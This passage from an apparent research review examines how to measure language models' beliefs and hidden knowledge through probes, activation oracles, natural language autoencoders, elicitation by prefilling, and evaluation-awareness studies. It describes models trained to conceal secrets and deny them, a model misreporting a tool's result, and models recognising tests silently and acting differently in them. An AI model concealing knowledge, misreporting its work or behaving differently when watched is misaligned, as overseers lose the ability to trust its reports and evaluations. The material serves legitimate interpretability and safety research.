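One planted belief also made models less likely to express what they knew. Models trained to react as if they were incapable chose "I don't know" much more often than models trained on the opposite belief. Without that option, the two groups answered about the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. The researchers use "belief" to mean only a pattern of responses. They showed that the pattern spreads, which is one of Slocum and colleagues' tests, but they didn't test whether it survives contrary evidence.

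### Getting a model to give up a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, one followed instructions written in a code, and one answered as if the user were a woman or, in another version, a man. To check the training, the researchers tested each kind on a task that required the secret, and the models did about as well as models without this training that were given the secret in their prompt.

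A smaller AI model then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. Asking directly rarely worked, because the researchers had trained the models to resist it. The best techniques were still forms of questioning. One was to begin the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret might not apply. With either technique, the guesser identified the user's gender and the coded instructions more than 90 per cent of the time.

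Cywiński and colleagues also tried internal methods, such as translating activations from the middle of the model into the words they most resemble. These helped, but less than the other methods. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of the secret when it refuses. In an earlier version of the study, internal methods looked much better at finding the secret word because the training data was almost entirely about the secrets, which left unusually strong traces in the activations. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

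When the models refused direct questions about the secret word, every technique did badly, although asking for the word in another language helped. A probe wouldn't be much use either, because it can only choose between the categories it was trained on, such as male and female users, and can't name a word that nobody included.

### Models that describe activations

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to take another model's activations as input and give open-ended answers to questions about them. The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples from an ordinary model and could then use it on retrained copies of that model. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these oracles can recover secrets that came from training and never appeared in the conversation.

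A natural language autoencoder has two parts. One describes a model's activations in words, and the other reconstructs the activations from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, so the description has to contain information that helps reconstruct the activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that developers commonly use these systems to audit models before release.

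These descriptions do fairly well on secret words, where questioning did worst. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve models trained to hide one of three words. The descriptions named the secret at 14 to 27 per cent of the tokens examined, although the prompts never contained it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered both the word and the fact that the model was concealing it, using tokens from before the conversation's content. In most cases, a model's descriptions also named its own word considerably more often than the other models' descriptions did. These studies used different models and measures of success from Cywiński and colleagues, so they don't show that descriptions are better overall. Someone who doesn't know the secret also has to pick it out from everything else in the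 descriptions.

An oracle's fluent description of a model's activations may not reflect their deeper content. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. It may also answer from its own knowledge. A planted secret is a good test because neither shortcut reveals it, but success on that test doesn't show that the oracle can read ordinary facts from activations. An oracle asked which drug the kidney model's activations represented might name the right one because the oracle itself knew it.

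Descriptions can also be wrong in their details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed specific claims in descriptions of a Qwen model's activations and checked whether this made the activations rebuilt from them worse. In some cases, only about 2 per cent of the claims made any difference, so a description could pass the test by getting the gist right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can miss particular concepts after training on models with secret words.

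Even an accurate description may not justify the word "belief". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a state described as a belief could instead represent a feature of the input that usually accompanies that belief. For example, activations described as the kidney model's belief that a patient is ill might only represent the file's resemblance to those of ill patients. The existing tests would give the same result in either case.

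### Was the belief really planted?

All these comparisons assume that the training produced the intended belief. Smith and colleagues had hoped to rely on this assumption, but concluded that checking for a planted belief is much the same as checking for any other. Researchers check by questioning the model, watching what it does or using a probe, which are the methods the planted belief was meant to test. If a probe finds nothing, either the probe or the planting may have failed. Training the model to deny the belief makes it harder to tell which, because its answers can no longer confirm that the belief is there.

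Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. In the gender models, for example, the secret changes the advice they give even when they deny having it. Researchers can use such behaviour to check that a belief was planted, without relying on the model's reports or the probe being tested. They can also compare the model with a copy without this training to show that the training caused the difference.

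The effect of the training is less certain. A model trained to give advice suited to women may have learned only to give that kind of advice, without representing anything about the user. Smith and colleagues note that it may also be playing a role. Effects far from the training examples are harder to explain in these ways. For example, training a model to write about cakes baked at 450°F could easily teach it a phrase, but a phrase wouldn't explain why it gives a higher estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.

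The proposal also limits which beliefs researchers can study. A false belief about who wrote an obscure book changes almost nothing that a model does, yet the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues reported consists of facts of this kind. A method that finds beliefs with obvious effects on behaviour may miss such facts. Planted facts may also be stored differently from ordinary ones, as the experiment with birthdays suggests.

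Researchers can still make the test fairer by planting one belief in half of a group of models and a conflicting belief in the rest, using the same amount and style of training. They would check from the models' actions that both beliefs had taken hold, then see whether they could tell from a probe or a description which belief each model had. Detecting that a model had been retrained would not be enough, because all of them had been.

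## How independent are the kinds of evidence, and what if they disagree?

Suppose the kidney model reports that it knows which drug treats a rare disease, and a probe of its activations also indicates that it does. How much the probe adds depends on how each can go wrong. Two kinds of evidence are independent if they don't share causes of error. More exactly, among the questions the model can answer, the report must be positive equally often whether the probe is positive or negative, and the same must hold among the questions it can't answer. Across all the questions, the two should still tend to agree, because knowledge makes both more likely to be positive.

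Suppose each gives a positive result for 80 per cent of the answers the model knows (a hit rate of 0.8) and for 20 per cent of those it doesn't know (a false-positive rate of 0.2). We start out thinking that the model is as likely as not to know the drug. One positive result raises the probability to 80 per cent. If both are positive and their errors are independent, it rises to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

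Now suppose that when the probe gives a false positive, the report repeats it 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because a familiar-sounding disease misleads both. Both are then wrong about 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 of the answers the model doesn't know, and the probability is only

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.12) ≈ 0.84.

If the report always matched the probe, it would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 80 per cent.

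Two measures can also miss the same knowledge. Training that makes a model reluctant to discuss drugs could stop it from naming the drug and also lead it to deny knowing the name. The table gives the probability that the model has the knowledge for each combination of results, with the overall hit and false-positive rates kept the same.

| How the errors are related | Both positive | One positive, one negative | Both negative |
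|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% of false positives repeated | 84% | 67% | 5% |
| 60% of misses repeated | 95% | 33% | 16% |
| Results always match | 80% | Never happens | 20% |

Conflicting results cancel out only in the top row. If two measures tend to make the same false positives, they seldom disagree about a model that doesn't know, so a disagreement is evidence that the model knows. Shared misses make a disagreement evidence that it doesn't know. They also make two negative results less convincing, since a model that denies knowing something and fails to produce it still has a 16 per cent chance of knowing it. Nobody has good estimates of these rates for most questions about language models, but it is often possible to tell which kind of error two measures are likely to share.

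### Shared causes of error

A model's answers and its reports about itself come from the same weights and training. If raters preferred caution, the kidney model might learn both to answer "No" about a patient and to say it isn't sure. Developers may also train a model's stated confidence on its record of right and wrong answers, as Kadavath and colleagues did. The confidence then partly summarises that record, so any marking mistakes will affect both.

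Probes depend on the experimenter's answer key. If the key marks a popular misconception as true, a model that has absorbed the misconception will score well, and a probe trained on the key will learn to classify it as true. The experimenter also chooses what the labels mean. Friedman and Duede point out that probes of the Othello model gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares by colour or by whose turn it was. When researchers plant a belief in a model, they often check that it worked by questioning the model, so eliciting the belief with later questions isn't separate confirmation.

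If a model's belief that a patient is ill produces its report, its probe score and its recommendation of a test, all three are evidence of the belief because they share that cause. A shared cause is a problem when it could produce all three without the belief. Researchers can rule out some such causes by design, for instance by testing a probe on questions whose answer key somebody else wrote.

### Does behaviour or internal evidence have priority?

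Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods can't be the final authority when measures conflict, because they can't distinguish belief from acceptance. A barrister who acts on a client's innocence without believing in it accepts the claim in this sense. Suppose a hospital tells the kidney model to assume, for a training exercise, that a certain patient is ill. The model's state for "this patient is ill" could then guide its answers and fit with its other states, and similar states could occur in many other subjects. The state would meet many of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief, even though the model might only be accepting the claim.

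Belief responds to evidence, whereas acceptance depends on practical stakes. Suppose a model treats a patient as ill during an exercise but stops when the exercise ends, although the patient's file hasn't changed. The model had probably only accepted the diagnosis, without believing it. A probe trained on sentences labelled true and false isn't designed to detect this difference. Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem for theories that treat a mind as fragmented, so that different settings bring out different beliefs.

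They also argue that researchers can learn from behaviour what to look for inside a system. Their best example is weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish catch prey that such signals mostly come from other fish, while signals from prey reach a small part of the body. When they tried localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

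The argument about acceptance supports testing in varied settings more than it supports putting behaviour first. A researcher could run a probe before, during and after the hospital's exercise. If the state disappeared when the exercise ended, that would be internal evidence of acceptance. But the researcher would still need behavioural evidence to establish that the state functions as a belief. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods, only the claim that they are all, or even the largest part, of what is needed.

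Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about internal measurements. They think the question of whether language models have beliefs is easier to settle on a representationalist view, because evidence from behaviour is much more limited for these models than for people, while we have "perfect internal access" to them. The access is perfect only in that we can read every number. We still have to work out what the numbers represent, and whether the states behind them guide behaviour stably enough to be beliefs.

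Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a case where internal access helped explain a false statement. A software tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. This could have been deliberate deception or a slip. Researchers traced the computation and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier answer overrode the tool's result. Patterns of activity associated with deception appeared only after the model had given the number. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

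Anthropic concludes that the model did not intend to deceive when it misreported the result, but recognised afterwards that its answer was misleading. It would be very hard to establish that order from the model's answers alone. However, the conclusion depends on whether the researchers correctly identified the patterns that represent deception, and they identified them partly from the texts in which the patterns are active.

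Internal evidence is therefore strongest for explaining how a model produced an answer, or when training has made its answers uninformative, while behaviour is the strongest evidence of whether a state functions as a belief across many situations. To test this, Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. A single test with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 99 per cent, higher than two independent tests like those in the example above would.

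### Does a model know when it is in a test?

Researchers have used every kind of evidence to study evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model recognises that it is in a test and not in ordinary use. This knowledge is unusual because it concerns the model's present situation, so it can vary from prompt to prompt. Researchers know which prompts are tests, but they can't infer from that which ones the model recognised. A model may treat a test as an ordinary request, or suspect a test when a real user writes something odd.

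The UK AI Security Institute compared what Claude models mentioned unprompted with what they said when asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. A model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company, and the researchers measure separately whether it can distinguish tests from real use and whether it tends to do so. The results for Opus 4.6 are in Anthropic's system card.

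| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the test unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Calls a single test conversation a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Unprompted mentions suggest that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but answers to direct questions suggest that it recognised them more often. The rise from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent in those answers probably exaggerates the improvement, because a model can hesitate to call a conversation a test even when it can tell the difference. When choosing between two conversations, Opus 4.5 picked the right one 72 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and Opus 4.6 improved on that by only eight points. Asking also raises the possibility of a test, so none of these answers proves that the model had thought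 of it during the original conversation.

Unprompted mentions also depend heavily on the test. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, saw so many of them in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment of the model.

#### Written reasoning and probes

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probes with written output in six open models. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. They then tested it on prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark and from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At the best layer, every model's probe separated the two sources with an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

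The models rarely wrote about being in a test. Another AI model scored 3,000 outputs from each on a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of it), and at least 93.9 per cent of every model's outputs scored 0. The two measures agreed to some extent about stages of training. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, the probe's accuracy rose after the first stage of chatbot training, and the share of outputs scoring above 0 rose from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent. But across individual prompts, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19.

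That figure is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems. If only 6 per cent of outputs score above 0, the other 94 per cent are tied, so even a probe that ranked all of the 6 per cent first would have a rank correlation of only about 0.4. For the model with the fewest mentions, the maximum would be about 0.07. Still, a random direction matched or beat the probe's best correlation in four of the six models, so there is little sign that the probe predicted what the models would write.

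It is also hard to measure what a model's text expresses. Heidari and colleagues scored all the outputs again with looser instructions, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the Olmo models with chatbot training, the share showing some awareness of being tested rose from 3–6 per cent to 57–67 per cent. The two sets of scores agreed little more than chance would predict about which outputs showed awareness. One output scored 95 although the model never mentioned a test and was working out how to play a supermarket manager who must blame a closure on local safety. The researchers read 80 outputs with this kind of disagreement, and only four explicitly mentioned a test.

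Probe directions affected what the models wrote. Pushing activations towards the "evaluator" side raised the average score on the stricter scale by up to 1.5 points in one model and by about 0.2 in another. A direction can therefore influence whether a model mentions a test even if it doesn't predict which prompts will lead the model to do so.

#### A model that signals without words

To compare probes with a better label, researchers need a model that shows on each prompt whether it has recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning.

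When the prompt identified it as one of these models, it added the sign to 99.7 per cent of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5 per cent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Stating in the prompt that this was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3 per cent, and stating that it was not reduced the MMLU figure to 0.1 per cent. The sign therefore depended on more than the format of the questions.

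Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it. They compared ten probes, activation oracles, and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it tends to make more likely. These are the AUROCs for the best version of each, using activations from before the model began to reason.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
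|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these figures are inflated, because Donnelly and colleagues report the best of many versions. The BBH results mean little, since the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

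One of the ten probes was built from contrasting prompts by Tim Hua and colleagues, whose method Heidari and colleagues also followed. Its median AUROC was 0.485, no better than guessing. The scores above 0.7 that Heidari and colleagues found are compatible with this, because separating a benchmark from ordinary conversations is a different task from predicting which prompts within one collection a model will treat as a test. Adding the probe's direction to the activations still raised the rate of section signs on HarmBench from 5 to 40.8 per cent, and subtracting it cut the rate to 0.2 per cent.

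The sign is also an imperfect label. It tended to appear where the original model had remarked that a question looked like one from an exam (a correlation of 0.42), but not where that model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). Some of the methods may have detected suspicion that the sign didn't indicate.

#### Changes in behaviour

A model may also act differently in tests without writing about them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (notes about kinds of data) to their Python code more often in tests. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A gap of 7.0 per cent in the use of type hints remained in one model and a gap of 65.3 per cent in another. Probes trained on prompts unrelated to coding still worked on the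 remaining text, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

These probes did better than most of those used to predict the section sign, perhaps because the test and ordinary prompts differed as groups. If a model behaves differently on two groups of prompts, it is responding to something that distinguishes them, which might be the idea of a test or a feature of the wording.

In ordinary models, researchers often look at refusals, since models that mention a test also tend to refuse harmful requests more often. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined why in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found neurons, which are individual numbers inside the models, whose values differed between sentences of reasoning that mentioned a test and those that didn't. Before any intervention, the rate of test mentions was between 12.6 and 51.8 per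 cent, depending on the model and benchmark. It fell to at most 1.4 per cent when they fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their usual values for sentences that didn't mention a test.

In one of the models, QwQ-32B, a probe's awareness score also fell, even on text that the researchers kept fixed. The model also refused less often, including in responses that had never mentioned a test, and the loss of written mentions explained only 4 to 10 per cent of this drop in refusals. When the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that pushed directly towards refusal, the drop shrank by about half, while mentions of tests stayed rare.

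So these mentions, probe scores and refusals partly come from the same neurons, and their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. For the same reason, if a model refuses less after being made less aware of tests, that doesn't show that awareness was causing the refusals, because the intervention may have weakened refusal directly. The probe result is also somewhat uncertain, because fixing randomly chosen neurons lowered the score too, by about half as much in one comparison.

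Anthropic had mixed results when it suppressed patterns associated with tests in Opus 4.6. Suppressing one of them made the model moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. In scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, bad behaviour stayed near zero even when mentions of tests fell substantially. Anthropic suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder about tests with real users.

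Descriptions of activations are another measure. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that such descriptions revealed cases where Opus 4.6 "believed, but did not say" that it was in a test, and that other methods supported this. That support is weaker if the same resemblance to a test could have misled all the methods.

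### Experiments for resolving disagreements

When two measures disagree, repeating them is less useful than finding a situation where the possible explanations predict different results. The table applies this to the main patterns of disagreement.

| Pattern | Rival explanations | Experiment that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts correctly but denies knowing the fact | It used a cue unrelated to the fact; it can't report what it used; training taught it to deny it | Change the fact but keep the cues, and see whether the action changes. Then compare its denials with those of a copy without the training |
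| It says something false, but a truth probe is positive | It is lying; it is playing a part; the probe detects something that usually goes with truth | Remove the reason to mislead, then ask it to leave the role. Retrain the probe on cases where truth and the expected answer differ |
| It claims to know but answers wrongly | It is overconfident; it slipped; it holds a false belief | Rephrase the question and allow more reasoning. A false belief should produce the same error and affect related answers |
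| Its stated probability doesn't fit its decision | It weighs errors differently from what we assumed; it reasoned differently each time; it misreports | Ask for both after the same reasoning, then vary the costs. Use bets on a proxy to check for misreporting |
| It acts on a claim in one setting but not in another | It only accepts the claim; its belief changed; its beliefs are fragmented | Change the stakes with the evidence fixed, then the evidence with the stakes fixed. Return to the original setting |
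| It behaves differently in tests but never mentions them | It recognises tests silently; it responds to their format | Give ordinary requests the format of tests and tests the format of ordinary requests |
| Its behaviour suggests knowledge, but a probe finds none | The probe looks for the wrong feature or at the wrong layer; the behaviour relies on a shortcut | Train new probes on examples of the same kind at every layer. Test the behaviour where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
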